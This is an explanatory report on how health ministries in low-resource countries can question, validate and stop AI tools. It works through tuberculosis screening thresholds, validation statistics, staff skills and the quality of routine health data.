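# Human oversight of AI in low-resource health ministries: the skills needed to question and validate its outputs

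## What does it mean for a health ministry to check an AI system?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system and have the skill, information, time and authority to correct or stop it. In medicine, the phrase usually suggests a doctor who disagrees with a machine about one patient. A health ministry has a wider job because it chooses AI systems for hundreds or thousands of clinics, supplies much of the data they run on, and answers to the public when they fail. The job is hardest for low-resource health ministries, meaning national or local government health authorities with too little money, staff or infrastructure for their duties. Most of them are in low- and middle-income countries, and a growing number are adopting AI that reads X-rays, forecasts demand for medicines, flags patients at risk or advises clinic staff.

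Rwanda, for example, hosts the pilot of Horizon1000, a programme for 1,000 African clinics and the communities around them. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI committed $50 million in funding and technology to it in January 2026 (OpenAI, *Horizon 1000*, 2026), and they want to reach all the clinics by 2028. The planned uses include support for clinical decisions, paperwork, patient intake and referrals (Capital FM, *Rwanda Pioneers Africa's First AI Partnership with OpenAI and Gates Foundation*, 2026). These tools are attractive because Rwanda has about one health worker per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends four (Adegoke, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, 2026). In late July, allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) still described the deployment as a plan and gave no count of clinics already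 using the tools.

Kenya has more than 107,000 community health promoters, who visit homes, screen people for common conditions and refer them to clinics. They have enrolled about 9.4 million households on eCHIS, a national electronic system, according to figures President William Ruto gave in KBC's *Ruto pledges enhanced welfare for community health promoters*. In March 2026 the Ministry of Health announced a partnership with the technology company Causal Foundry to build AI into eCHIS (Ngugi, 2026, *AI to Help 100,000 Kenyan Health Workers Track Patients in Real Time*). The company's tools are meant to help manage health data and guide clinical decisions. The ministry may also adopt other AI tools. Its statement of 21 November 2026, *PS Oluga Explores Opportunities for AI in Healthcare Delivery*, describes talks with the AI developer Anthropic about clinical decisions, diagnosis and disease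 surveillance, but announces no purchase.

### How data and decisions move

Three levels of a health system matter here. Clinics and their community health workers treat people and record the care they give. District offices supervise the clinics and allocate supplies and staff; in Kenya, county governments do much of this. The central ministry sets treatment policy, signs the large contracts and decides which systems the country uses.

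Clinics send data to districts and the ministry through the routine health information system, which consists of registers, reports and databases. Typically, a nurse records each visit in a register and adds up the totals at the end of the month. A district officer looks over the totals and enters them in DHIS2, the open-source software that many ministries use to collect and analyse routine health data. Staff in the capital can then compare clinics, districts and months. Much of the data in DHIS2 consists of totals like these, which are enough to forecast malaria cases in a district. But a system that predicts which patient will miss an appointment needs individual records, which are often kept in separate software.

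Rwanda has gone further than most in linking individual records. More than 54,000 community health workers carry smartphones with a medical record system. Health centres can open those records, hospitals can monitor their surrounding areas, and the junior health minister can look for medicine shortages or clusters of fever from his office, as he explained in allAfrica's *How Digital Health Is Helping Reduce Maternal Deaths*. Such information has traditionally travelled upwards, but Eric Remera, who directs the country's National Health Intelligence Centre, told KT Press for *Five Years On, Rwanda Is Leading the Edge of Digital Health* (2026) that Rwanda wants to change that direction so that health workers benefit too. AI makes this change more consequential because it turns the figures a clinic reports into recommendations for the clinic, and those recommendations can reflect mistakes in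 its register.

People at each level also know different things. In Isiolo County, in northern Kenya, supervisors used to review each community volunteer's figures every month in front of the other volunteers. *How Kenya and Burundi Turned Health Volunteers Into Data Workers* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) describes a 2022 session in which one volunteer had visited all 68 of her households and recorded no pregnancies and no newborns. She said the mothers had gone elsewhere to deliver. Staff in Nairobi would see a zero on a screen. Someone in Isiolo could at least ask whether it meant no births, births elsewhere, or a form that nobody filled in.

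### Four kinds of AI and the decisions they affect

Image screening software scores images. The main example in poorer countries is computer-aided detection (CAD), which scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. People whose score passes a set threshold go on to a further test, usually of sputum. A lower threshold finds more people with the disease but also sends more healthy people for testing, so the official who sets it also affects how much the laboratory spends.

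Forecasting and allocation systems affect where medicines, vaccines and staff go. Zahid, Sharma and Ahmed (2026) report in *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* that public health bodies have tried these systems in pilots and early projects. They argue that choosing what such a system should optimise is a political and ethical decision, and that agencies should not treat it as a neutral technical setting. For instance, a system that minimises waste may leave a remote clinic with small and irregular demand unacceptably short of stock, even if its forecast is accurate.

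Patient risk prediction identifies people who may need help soon, and so affects who gets a call, a visit or a referral. PROMPTS, a text-message service for mothers who use public clinics in 24 Kenyan counties, does a version of this. WVIA's *To prevent deaths in childbirth* (2026) reports that the service receives about 15,000 questions a day, and that its software marks roughly 7% of messages as possibly urgent and sends them to a nurse. That is about 1,000 messages a day for the nurses. If the software flagged twice as many, the service would need more nurses or the urgent cases would wait.

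Risk prediction can also go wrong in ways that cannot be seen in any single case. *From resistance to readiness* (Acosta, 2026) describes a well-known example from the United States. In 2019, researchers found that a widely used algorithm had treated past spending on care as a sign of medical need. Black patients had spent less because they had worse access to care, so the algorithm rated them healthier than equally sick white patients. Correcting the error would have raised Black patients' enrolment in extra care programmes from 17.7% to 46.5%. A ministry whose records count clinic visits could similarly underestimate need in districts where people cannot reach a clinic.

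Large language models (LLMs) are AI models trained on text that answer questions and draft documents. An LLM assistant affects what a clinician asks, examines, prescribes or writes down. One such assistant, AI Consult, works inside the patient records of Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic group. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer there, described treating a four-month-old with fever and a runny nose. The tool flagged the baby's breathing and heart rates, she examined the child further, and a referral led to the discovery of a congenital heart defect. Ezeobi (2026), in *How Gates Foundation is Championing AI to Address Africa's Development Challenges*, reports the story from an event organised by the Gates Foundation. The story illustrates how an alert can help, but it is not evidence of how often the alerts are right. LLM assistants are also hard to test because they produce free text and may answer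 the same question differently on different days.

### Questioning, validating and stopping

Checking these systems involves three easily confused tasks. The first, questioning an output, means judging whether one AI recommendation is right for the case or district at hand. A nurse asks whether the child in front of her looks as ill as the software suggests. A district officer sees a forecast of falling demand for malaria drugs and asks whether cases really fell or the clinics ran out of tests. Each then accepts the recommendation or overrides it by changing or rejecting it.

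However well staff do this, they will not learn how often the system is wrong, because staff at a single clinic see few cases and may never hear what happened to the people they sent home. Validation measures how often the system is wrong by comparing its outputs with known outcomes, to establish whether it performs well enough for its intended use. Local validation makes this comparison using data from the country's own population. It has to be done before staff rely on the system and repeated while they use it, because performance changes as the patients, the data or the software change, which is known as drift.

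Uganda's Ministry of Health has tested an AI system for assessing fever by comparing its answers with those of village health workers. The ministry's partners put the system into the software that the workers use in four districts. For four months it interpreted each case without showing its answer to the workers, who made their own assessments. *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* (2026) reports very high agreement between the two and rightly praises the decision to hide the system's answers, since workers could not defer to advice they never saw. But the article gives no percentage or number of cases, and it treats the system's accuracy as settled. Agreement does not establish accuracy, because if the workers miss a fifth of malaria cases, a system that always agrees with them misses the same fifth. A ministry would need a reference answer, such as a laboratory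 result, for at least a sample of the cases.

Stopping an AI system affects the whole service, and it goes more smoothly when officials have made most of the decision in advance. Zahid and colleagues advise agencies to specify beforehand which results would trigger retraining, suspension, outside review or replacement. A ministry can also stop only part of a system's use, for example by suspending CAD for children but keeping it for adults, or by returning one province to manual forecasts. In every case staff need a fallback, and a clinic that no longer has paper forms or staff who can read X-rays cannot easily switch the software off.

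### What overseers need

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework published in March 2026 by Gaube, Langer and colleagues, describes what human oversight needs in order to work. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law requires it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues judge oversight by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe.

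Checking an AI system can involve at least three layers of human oversight. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist changes an AI-written report. Systemic oversight examines many cases together and leads to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. In a ministry, real-time oversight would fall roughly to clinics and districts, systemic oversight to analysts and technical staff, and compliance oversight to the officials who hold the contract.

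At every layer, the framework covers the overseers' abilities, authority and responsibilities, and the technology that supports them. A district officer needs the ability to see that a recommendation makes no sense, the authority to override it, a clear assignment to do so with hours set aside, and technology such as logs, warnings or a dashboard that shows errors. Oversight can fail if even one of these is missing. An officer may know that a forecast is wrong but lack the authority to change the medicine order. A manager in the capital who can suspend a system may receive no information about its mistakes. Gaube and colleagues warn that when people have responsibility without the power to prevent harm, oversight creates only an illusion of control, and the overseer may end up taking the blame.

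The framework grew out of a 2025 research seminar in Germany. The researchers tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, and found that it exposed unclear duties. They did not measure whether it reduced harm, and none of the four cases involved a ministry, so the framework is best read as a careful list of things to arrange for oversight.

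WHO guidance sets out similar but broader expectations for governments. Zahid and colleagues summarise it as calling for the protection of human autonomy, wellbeing and safety, transparency, accountability, inclusiveness and equity, with an emphasis on human oversight. They find that it does not explain how a public health agency should turn these principles into specific capabilities. The Pan American Health Organization has a more practical toolkit that governments can use to assess whether their policies, infrastructure and workforce are ready for AI, but a readiness score does not specify which staff should do which tasks.

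### Which role needs which skill

Checking an AI system draws on four groups of skills. Statistics covers error rates, samples and thresholds. Data engineering means moving, joining and cleaning data so that the AI system receives the inputs it was designed for. System maintenance means keeping the software, devices and connections running and recording every change to them. Interpretation in context means knowing the disease, the district and how data are usually reported well enough to tell a real pattern from an artefact.

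No post needs all four in depth. In the table, "basic" means a person can follow an explanation and ask a sensible question, "working" means they can carry out routine checks, and "deep" means they can design the checks and deal with the unexpected. The levels are judgements based on the duties of each post.

| Role | Statistics | Data engineering | System maintenance | Interpretation in context |
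|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme manager (runs, say, the tuberculosis programme) | Working: reads a validation report and weighs a threshold against the budget | Basic: knows which data the system uses | Basic: knows what the contract covers and who can suspend the system | Deep: knows the disease, the treatment policy and the cost of each kind of error |
| Data analyst | Deep: designs local validation and looks for drift | Working: traces a figure from DHIS2 back to the clinic's report | Basic: knows when the software changed | Working: asks districts about odd results |
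| System administrator | Basic: recognises an abnormal error count | Deep: builds and repairs the links between databases | Deep: manages updates, backups, access and failures | Basic: knows which services depend on the system |
| District officer | Basic: compares a recommendation with earlier months | Working: spots late, missing or implausible reports | Basic: reports faults and starts the manual fallback | Deep: knows the clinics, roads, seasons and population |

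Published competency proposals cover part of this work. *Artificial Intelligence as a Core Public Health Competency* (Brunelli, Fonda and Brusaferro, 2026) divides AI literacy into knowledge, skills and attitudes, and sets three cumulative tiers. Everyone who uses AI should be able to recognise an unreliable output. Those who select or evaluate systems also need to understand model validity, bias and the origin of the data. Senior leaders also need competence in governance, procurement and regulation. These tiers cover the district officer, the analyst and the programme manager, but not the system administrator, because the paper's definition includes using, judging and governing AI but not keeping it running.

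Zahid and colleagues include monitoring, incident response and the retirement of old systems in their framework, but they describe these as capabilities of an agency and leave each agency to assign them to people. Nine experts rated the framework's four areas, and on average 86% to 91% of them judged the contents relevant. These ratings show agreement about what the framework should contain, but no agency has yet shown that following it prevents mistakes. Acosta, writing in March 2026, found no validated AI competency framework for population health. The proposal that Brunelli and colleagues published that September is a viewpoint article, not supported by a trial.

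For a ministry with few specialists, the larger omission is that the proposals do not say what to do when posts are empty or one person fills several. Gaube and colleagues realistically allow for one person in several roles, but their framework does not work out the risks. An analyst who runs DHIS2, recommends the AI system and then validates it is checking her own advice, and if she resigns, the ministry loses all three functions at once. The proposals also do not give a minimum set of skills that a ministry should have before it switches a system on. The closest they come to an order of priority is a comment from members of Zahid and colleagues' panel with experience of low- and middle-income countries, who said that basic data governance may have to come before advanced monitoring. That seems right, because a ministry that does not know which clinics failed to report last month cannot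 tell whether a change in an AI system's alerts comes from the disease, the software or the missing forms.

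## What statistics does a reviewer need?

A tuberculosis programme that uses computer-aided detection (CAD) has to decide which score sends a person for a sputum test. Making that decision well takes most of the statistics that a reviewer needs for any AI system that flags people. More and more programmes face this decision. WHO has recommended CAD since 2021 as a substitute for human readers of chest X-rays, who are very scarce in some places. Adamawa State in Nigeria, for example, had two certified radiologists in its public sector in 2022 for about 4.5 million people (Creswell, Vo and colleagues, 2023, *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software*). In March 2026, India began a 100-day screening campaign with 2,000 hand-held X-ray devices whose images AI can read, about four times as many as in its previous campaign (The Indian Express, *AI-powered TB screening,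 faster nutrition aid*).

WHO advises programmes to calibrate a CAD product's threshold locally and then keep monitoring it, even if the product has met WHO's performance standards. Six products had met those standards for people aged 15 and over by June 2025, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). Some manufacturers recommend a threshold and others leave the choice to the buyer, but WHO's advice applies in both cases.

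### Four measures and one example

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software clears. Prevalence is the share of everyone screened who has the disease. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have it. Most CAD studies establish who has the disease using Xpert, a molecular test for tuberculosis bacteria in sputum, sometimes together with a laboratory culture.

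Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, and the software has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity at the chosen threshold. WHO set these figures in 2014 as the minimum for a test that decides who needs further testing. According to *Bridging the analog divide* (2026), WHO (2025) has since published new targets for three types of screening test, including 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity for one of them. The table shows the results for these 10,000 people at two levels of prevalence.

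| | 1% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with tuberculosis | 100 | 500 |
| People with tuberculosis whom the software flags | 90 | 450 |
| People with tuberculosis whom the software misses | 10 | 50 |
| People without tuberculosis | 9,900 | 9,500 |
| People without tuberculosis whom the software flags | 2,970 | 2,850 |
| Everyone flagged | 3,060 | 3,300 |
| Positive predictive value | 2.9% | 13.6% |

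The software performs equally well in both columns, but a flag means much less at 1% prevalence because nearly everyone screened is healthy and the software wrongly flags 30% of healthy people. To find one case, the laboratory runs 34 tests at 1% prevalence and about seven at 5%. An official who learns that 97% of flagged people are healthy might conclude that the software is broken, although it is performing as specified. The opposite mistake is to treat a flag as a diagnosis. If clinics at 1% prevalence started treatment without a confirmatory test, they would give tuberculosis drugs to 33 healthy people for every person who has the disease.

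Prevalence also changes when a programme screens different people. Health workers in the Indian state of Haryana used to screen vulnerable groups, such as smokers and people with diabetes. During the 2026 campaign they tried to X-ray every adult in villages that an AI-generated map marked as high-risk, as The Indian Express' *This AI tool helped raise TB detection by 251% in Haryana* describes. If tuberculosis is less common among all adults in those villages than among the vulnerable groups, a smaller share of the people the software flags will have it, even with the same software and threshold.

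Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. A reviewer can use statistics to work out how many extra tests are needed to find each extra case, but the programme manager has to decide whether finding that case justifies the extra tests.

### The same score can mean different things

CAD4TB, made by the Dutch company Delft Imaging, gives each X-ray a score from 0 to 100. In *CAD4TB software updates*, Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023) compared three versions of it on the same X-rays from 9,912 people in a rural district of KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa. Laboratory tests had confirmed tuberculosis in 99 of these people. The researchers calculated how a threshold of 40 would have performed with each version.

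| CAD4TB version | Overall accuracy (AUC) | Median score | Sent for testing at 40 | Confirmed cases missed at 40 | Threshold closest to the radiologist's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 28 | 27.0% | 20.2% | 40 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 35 | 45.9% | 11.1% | 47 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 11 | 10.3% | 33.3% | 20 |

A programme that switched from version 6 to version 7 but kept its threshold at 40 would have sent about 1,020 people for testing instead of about 4,550. It would also have missed 33 of the 99 confirmed cases instead of 11.

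Yet overall accuracy, usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), hardly moved. The AUC is the chance that the software scores a randomly chosen person with tuberculosis higher than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose an old version gives a sick person 60 and a healthy person 35, and a new version gives them 30 and 10. Both versions score the sick person higher, so the AUC is the same, but at a threshold of 40 the new version refers neither. This is roughly what happened to CAD4TB, whose median score fell from 35 to 11. Version 7 was not worse software, since at a threshold of 20 it found as many confirmed cases as version 5 did at 40.

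Fehr and colleagues could not say what had changed inside the software, because manufacturers treat that information as proprietary. A programme may therefore not know whether an update changes the scores or only reads images faster. Fehr and colleagues called for regulators to make companies disclose such changes. WHO's technical specification for manufacturers seeking prequalification, *Screening and Triage of TB using Computer Aided Detection Software*, sets minimum performance requirements. But a product can meet those requirements in every version and still need a new threshold each time.

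The comparison between versions is convincing because each version read the same X-rays. The percentages of missed cases are less certain, and probably too low. The study collected sputum only from people who had symptoms or whose version 5 score was above 25, and some of them could not produce any. That left 4,936 people, half of those screened, without a sputum result. Any of them who had tuberculosis are not among the 99 confirmed cases, so they were not counted as missed. If ten of them had tuberculosis and version 7 scored all ten below 40, it would have missed 43 of 109 cases, or 39%.

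A much larger study in Uganda shows how much an estimate of sensitivity can depend on assumptions about people who weren't tested. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened 52,835 people with qXR, an Indian product that scores X-rays from 0 to 1. For most of the study they asked for sputum from everyone who scored 0.1 or more, a very low threshold, but 83% of people scored below it. The researchers had to assume how many of these low scorers had tuberculosis. The estimated sensitivity of the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5 was 79.1% if 0.1% of them had it, and 65.6% if 0.3% did.

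A difference of two people in every thousand therefore changed the estimate by more than 13 points. It also determines whether the software comes close to WHO's newer minimum for one type of screening test, which is 90% sensitivity with 60% specificity. At a threshold of 0.1, qXR's estimated sensitivity was 89.9% under the first assumption and 74.5% under the second. The first assumption is better supported because it draws on another Ugandan study that tested everyone, but a reviewer should ask for both figures.

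Scores can also shift upwards. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, tested two versions of a South Korean product on stored X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, of whom 280 had tuberculosis. At a threshold of 0.217, sensitivity was 90.4% in the older version and 96.4% in the newer one, while specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%. The newer version would have found 17 more cases but required 570 more tests, an increase of 36.4%. With its threshold raised to 0.480, the newer version performed almost exactly as the older one did at 0.217.

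So a CAD4TB user who ignored the update would have missed more cases, and a Lunit user who did the same would have overloaded the laboratory. The Lunit study is good evidence of this shift but a poor basis for choosing a threshold, because radiologists had judged most of its 2,708 X-rays abnormal, and few people at a real screening event have abnormal X-rays.

The right threshold depends on the population as well as the version. In Dhaka, version 7 of CAD4TB reached 90% sensitivity at a threshold of 50 (Qin, Barrett and colleagues, 2022, *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*). In South Africa and Lesotho, it needed a threshold of 21 to do the same (Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues, 2025, *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*). A likely reason is that everyone in the Dhaka sample had symptoms,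 whereas most of the southern African sample came from a survey of the general population. People with symptoms tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to see on an X-ray. Sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on who is screened as well as on the software. The worked example above simplified this by keeping them constant while prevalence changed.

Some groups within a country may also need different thresholds. Nzimande and colleagues found that version 7 reached 90% sensitivity at a threshold of 16 in people who had never had tuberculosis and 38 in people who had, whose scarred lungs are hard to read. The threshold for 90% sensitivity also ranged from 7 to 39 across five X-ray machines, but those extremes come from 48 and 17 cases, too few to act on. In Uganda, separate thresholds by age and sex raised sensitivity only from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity. A ministry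 with one analyst probably has better uses for her time, but it should at least record each threshold with the product, version and population it was chosen for.

### Setting a threshold in Manila

Many programmes cannot run a large study before they start screening. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, and its research centre Epicentre developed a shorter method with Manila's health department. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked in Tondo, a very crowded district where the project offered screening to people aged 15 and over from a truck with an X-ray machine. The project used version 7 of CAD4TB.

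Between May and October 2022, the team's radiologists read 641 X-rays and referred 224 people, or 35%, for an Xpert test. The team then ran the same X-rays through CAD4TB and ranked the scores from highest to lowest. The 224th score was 27.03, so a threshold of about 27 would refer as many people as the radiologists did. The team chose 25 because it preferred to start with too many referrals and then raise the threshold.

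The laboratory could handle 30 tests a day from the software's referrals, and the truck screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most about 35% of them. With more referrals, results would come late, and many people in Tondo move often enough that staff might not find them again. In the first two weeks the software referred 37.5% of people. The team recalculated and raised the threshold to 28, which would have referred about 33%.

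Nearly eight months later the team examined narrow bands of scores just above the threshold of 28. Among people who scored 28 to 31, 7 of 473 samples (1.5%) were positive, compared with 12 of 347 (3.5%) among those who scored 32 to 35. These rates are a better guide to setting the threshold than the average. At a threshold of 28 the laboratory found one case for about every seven tests overall, but in the lowest band it needed 68 tests for each case. The team estimated that a threshold of 32 would have saved 402 tests and missed 7 of 340 cases, and it adopted that threshold in July 2023. Some staff had at first resisted lowering the sensitivity, and these figures helped to persuade them.

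| Threshold | People screened | Referred because of their score | Positive among those tested | Positive among everyone screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 88 | 37.5% | 2 of 32 (6%) | 2.3% |
| 28 | 7,994 | 32.6% | 392 of 2,585 (15.2%) | 4.9% |
| 32 | 5,658 | 24.7% | 239 of 1,377 (17.4%) | 4.2% |

The fourth column shows the positive predictive value measured in practice, which rose with the threshold, as it should. The first row contains only two cases, so it is almost useless for judging accuracy. The last column deserves more attention because the share of screened people found to have tuberculosis fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. Missing 7 cases in 340 would lower that share by only about 0.1 percentage points. The rest of the fall could mean that the truck visited neighbourhoods with less tuberculosis, or that the new threshold missed more people than the team estimated. It could also be due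 to chance, which alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time.

The Manila data cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the project tested sputum from very few people who scored below the threshold and had no symptoms. This group matters because a 2016 national survey found that 26% of people with tuberculosis in the Philippines had no symptoms.

Matching the radiologists' referral rate does not solve the problem either, because software and radiologists can each refer 35% of people but choose different ones. Even if they chose the same people, agreement would not establish accuracy, as in Uganda's fever pilot. The radiologist in KwaZulu-Natal missed about a fifth of confirmed cases.

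### The full study and its price

The fuller method is in WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, a 2021 toolkit from its research programme on tropical diseases, TDR. In the toolkit's main design, a programme X-rays everyone eligible and takes sputum from all of them, whatever their score. It can then calculate sensitivity and specificity at every threshold, and use an online tool to work out the number of missed cases and the cost of testing. With enough cases, it can do the same for people with HIV or a history of tuberculosis. Because everyone gives sputum, the programme can also find cases among people with no symptoms and a low score, whom the Manila project would have sent home.

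The difficulty is the number of people it takes. An estimate from a sample comes with a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. Suppose that a programme expects a sensitivity of 90% and wants to know it to within five points either way. The number of confirmed cases it needs is

1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 0.05² = 138.3, or 139 cases.

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, the 0.90 and 0.10 are the shares of cases found and missed, and the 0.05 is the margin of error. Only people with the disease count towards the sample, because sensitivity concerns only them. At 1% prevalence, the programme must screen and test about 13,900 people to find 139 cases. WHO rounds the number of cases down to 138 and gives 6,900 people at 2% prevalence and 27,600 at 0.5%.

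At the toolkit's price of $13 a test, 13,900 tests would cost about $181,000 before salaries and transport. A laboratory that can run 30 tests a day, 20 days a month, would need 23 months to finish them. Delft Imaging updates CAD4TB every year, so the company could replace the version being studied before the programme finishes its study.

Less sensitive software needs an even larger study. At an expected sensitivity of 80%, the formula gives 246 cases, or 24,600 people at 1% prevalence. With the 99 cases in KwaZulu-Natal, version 7's sensitivity of 79.8% at a threshold of 20 had a wide confidence interval, from 70.5% to 87.2%.

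Creswell and colleagues, who have run CAD programmes in several countries, consider the full study impractical for most. It takes time and money, delays use of the software, and needs repeating when the population or software version changes. Stop TB Partnership, an international organisation that supports tuberculosis programmes, lists it as the most demanding of four strategies. The least demanding is to "set and forget" a threshold. The two in between are to adjust the threshold when problems appear and to adjust it step by step against planned targets, which resembles what the Manila team did.

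Some shortcuts keep part of the full study's value. WHO's toolkit allows a programme to sample people with and without tuberculosis separately, which gives the same precision with only 276 people. But the cases then tend to come from clinic records, and because those patients are sicker, the software looks better than it will be in a village. In *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms*, Vanobberghen, Keter and Jacobs (2024) propose using national surveys that have already been paid for. These represent the population well, but they may lack laboratory results for some participants. Nzimande and colleagues had to leave out 33,284 people from Lesotho's survey because it had done laboratory tests only on those with symptoms, an abnormal X-ray or no X-ray.

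A programme could also test a random sample of the people its software clears. Suppose the Manila project had tested 300 of them, for about $3,900, and found no tuberculosis. As a simple rule, when none of *n* people sampled has a condition, the true rate is probably below 3 divided by *n*, which here is 1%. Around 4,260 people scored below the threshold of 32, so up to 43 of them might have had tuberculosis, compared with the 239 cases the project found. Sensitivity could then be as low as 85%. This bound is loose, but without the sample the project would have much less information about the people it did not test.

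The most useful investment may be a library of local X-rays, including ones that looked normal, each with a sputum result. The sputum testing is the expensive part, and it then happens only once. When a new version of the software arrives, an analyst can run the stored images through it in a few days and find the threshold that restores the old sensitivity, much as Codlin and colleagues did for Lunit. The library has to grow as the population and the X-ray machines change. Patients should also consent to this use of their images, and WHO's model protocol provides for that consent.

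### Errors that a reviewer could miss

None of the calculations above goes beyond a first course in statistics. Without them, though, a reviewer could accept some very bad results.

A supplier might report that its software is 99% accurate, meaning that it classifies 99% of people correctly. If 1% of the people screened have tuberculosis, software that clears everybody is also 99% accurate, but it finds no cases. The reviewer therefore has to ask for sensitivity and specificity separately, and for the threshold used to measure them.

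A borrowed threshold is harder to spot because the evidence behind it may be excellent. Qin and colleagues tested everyone in their Dhaka sample, which included 4,308 confirmed cases, and found that version 7 of CAD4TB reaches 90% sensitivity at a threshold score of 50. A programme in southern Africa could reasonably trust that finding. But in KwaZulu-Natal the same version missed a third of confirmed cases at a threshold of 40, and at 50 it would have missed at least as many.

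Small pilots also produce imprecise estimates. If software finds nine of ten known cases, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Such a pilot can show that the equipment works and that staff can use it, but not that the software meets WHO's target. Similarly, ten good answers from an LLM assistant are too few to show that it is safe.

A dangerous error can look like an improvement. If a programme in KwaZulu-Natal updated CAD4TB from version 6 to version 7 but kept its threshold at 40, its monthly report would show referrals falling by more than three-quarters. At that threshold, version 6 finds 88 cases among 4,550 referrals and version 7 finds 66 among 1,020, so the share of referred people with confirmed tuberculosis would rise from about 2% to more than 6%. The service would look cheaper and more precise to a manager, but it would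 miss three times as many people with tuberculosis. An analyst could catch this before the update by running a few hundred recent X-rays through both versions and counting how many score above 40.

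## How do staff check the data behind an AI output?

A reviewer can get every calculation right and still accept a bad recommendation if the input figures were wrong. Suppose a nurse at a rural clinic records 50 positive malaria tests in June. Staff add up the tests, write the total on a form and type it into DHIS2. A program then copies it into the model's input table, which has one row for each clinic and month. In August, a forecasting system uses that figure, among thousands of others, to recommend how much malaria medicine the district should order. An analyst who doubts the forecast needs to know how the figure could have become wrong at each step.

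### From the register to the monthly report

The register may be wrong. Konaté-Touré, Ngufor and colleagues (2025), in *Concordance of rapid diagnostic test results between health facility registers*, followed malaria test results at 64 public clinics in Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Uganda. A related evaluation at the same clinics found that 5.0% to 7.1% of the results in the registers were negative tests that staff had recorded as positive. Just over half of all recorded tests were positive, so a clinic with 50 recorded positives would have done about 90 tests, and about five of those positives would really be negative. Konaté-Touré and colleagues suggest that some health workers may do this deliberately to justify giving malaria treatment. A model trained on such registers would therefore partly learn to predict who received malaria drugs rather than who had malaria.

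Staff can find these errors by checking the register against the used tests, but not by comparing documents, because every later document repeats what the register says. In Benin, clinics keep the plastic test cassettes, and staff compare them with the register at monthly district meetings. Parts of Nigeria have a similar practice.

Adding up the register can introduce new errors. In Tanzania, a nurse or midwife does this by hand from several books, and a district coordinator quoted in *Exploring healthcare staff experiences with a hybrid paper/digital health management information system* (2025) says some forms are filled in badly or not at all. Using several books also makes double counting easy. A clinic with 50 malaria cases will report 56 if six pregnant women with malaria appear in both the outpatient and the antenatal register. *Assessment of the Quality of post-abortion care records*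 (2025), which covers 20 Ugandan health facilities, attributes inflated totals of antenatal visits in DHIS2 to double counting and faulty addition.

Staff recount the entries in the register and divide the total by the reported figure. Here, the recount is 50 and the reported figure is 56, so the ratio is 0.89. Chekol, Ketemaw and colleagues (2023) accepted ratios from 0.90 to 1.10 in their study of Ethiopian health centres, *Data quality and associated factors of routine health information system*, so they would have classed this clinic as over-reporting.

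A ratio can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the register shows 50 cases in June and 50 in July, but DHIS2 shows 60 and 40. Both total 100, so the ratio of the totals is 1. Adding up the monthly differences, ignoring their direction, gives 10 + 10 = 20, or 20% of the register total. This second measure reveals the errors but does not show whether a clinic tends to report too much or too little, which is why Konaté-Touré and colleagues used both kinds of measure.

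There were 58,304 positive tests in the registers, 62,903 on the monthly forms and 62,761 in DHIS2. Almost all of the excess therefore arose when clinic staff added up the registers, and very little when district staff typed in the totals. An analyst with one day for checking should spend it recounting registers. But she should not assume that every district has the same weak point. *From test result to surveillance record* (2026) argues that a clinic can do well at one transfer and make mistakes at the next.

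The monthly forms matched the registers much more closely in some places than in others. Average accuracy for positive tests was 96.4% in Benin and 66.4% in Nigeria, with 100% meaning an exact match. Within Nigeria, the median clinic scored 86.0% in Oyo State, which checks cassettes every month, and 42.7% in Sokoto State, which does not. The cassette checks may explain part of that gap, but the study had only a few clinics in each state and the states differ in many other ways. The researchers also chose clinics that reported regularly, so the average clinic may well be less accurate.

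*Stillbirth and newborn data quality and use* (2026) found major disagreements between registers and monthly reports in Ethiopia on every indicator it assessed, even with a tolerance of 20 percentage points. Only 30% of district health offices used the data to monitor performance. Staff who never use a figure have little reason to notice that it is wrong, and some of these figures may never have been put to serious use before being entered into an AI system.

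### From DHIS2 to the model

The 50 in DHIS2 can be accurate and still mislead, because the model compares it with figures from other clinics and earlier months, and with the size of the population.

Clinics open, close, merge and move between districts. If a new district takes over ten clinics from an old one, malaria appears to fall in the old district and break out in the new one. To find such changes, an analyst compares this month's list of clinic codes with last month's and asks the district to explain every code that has appeared or disappeared. Codes are more reliable than names for this check because software can count "St Mary's" and "Saint Marys" as two clinics.

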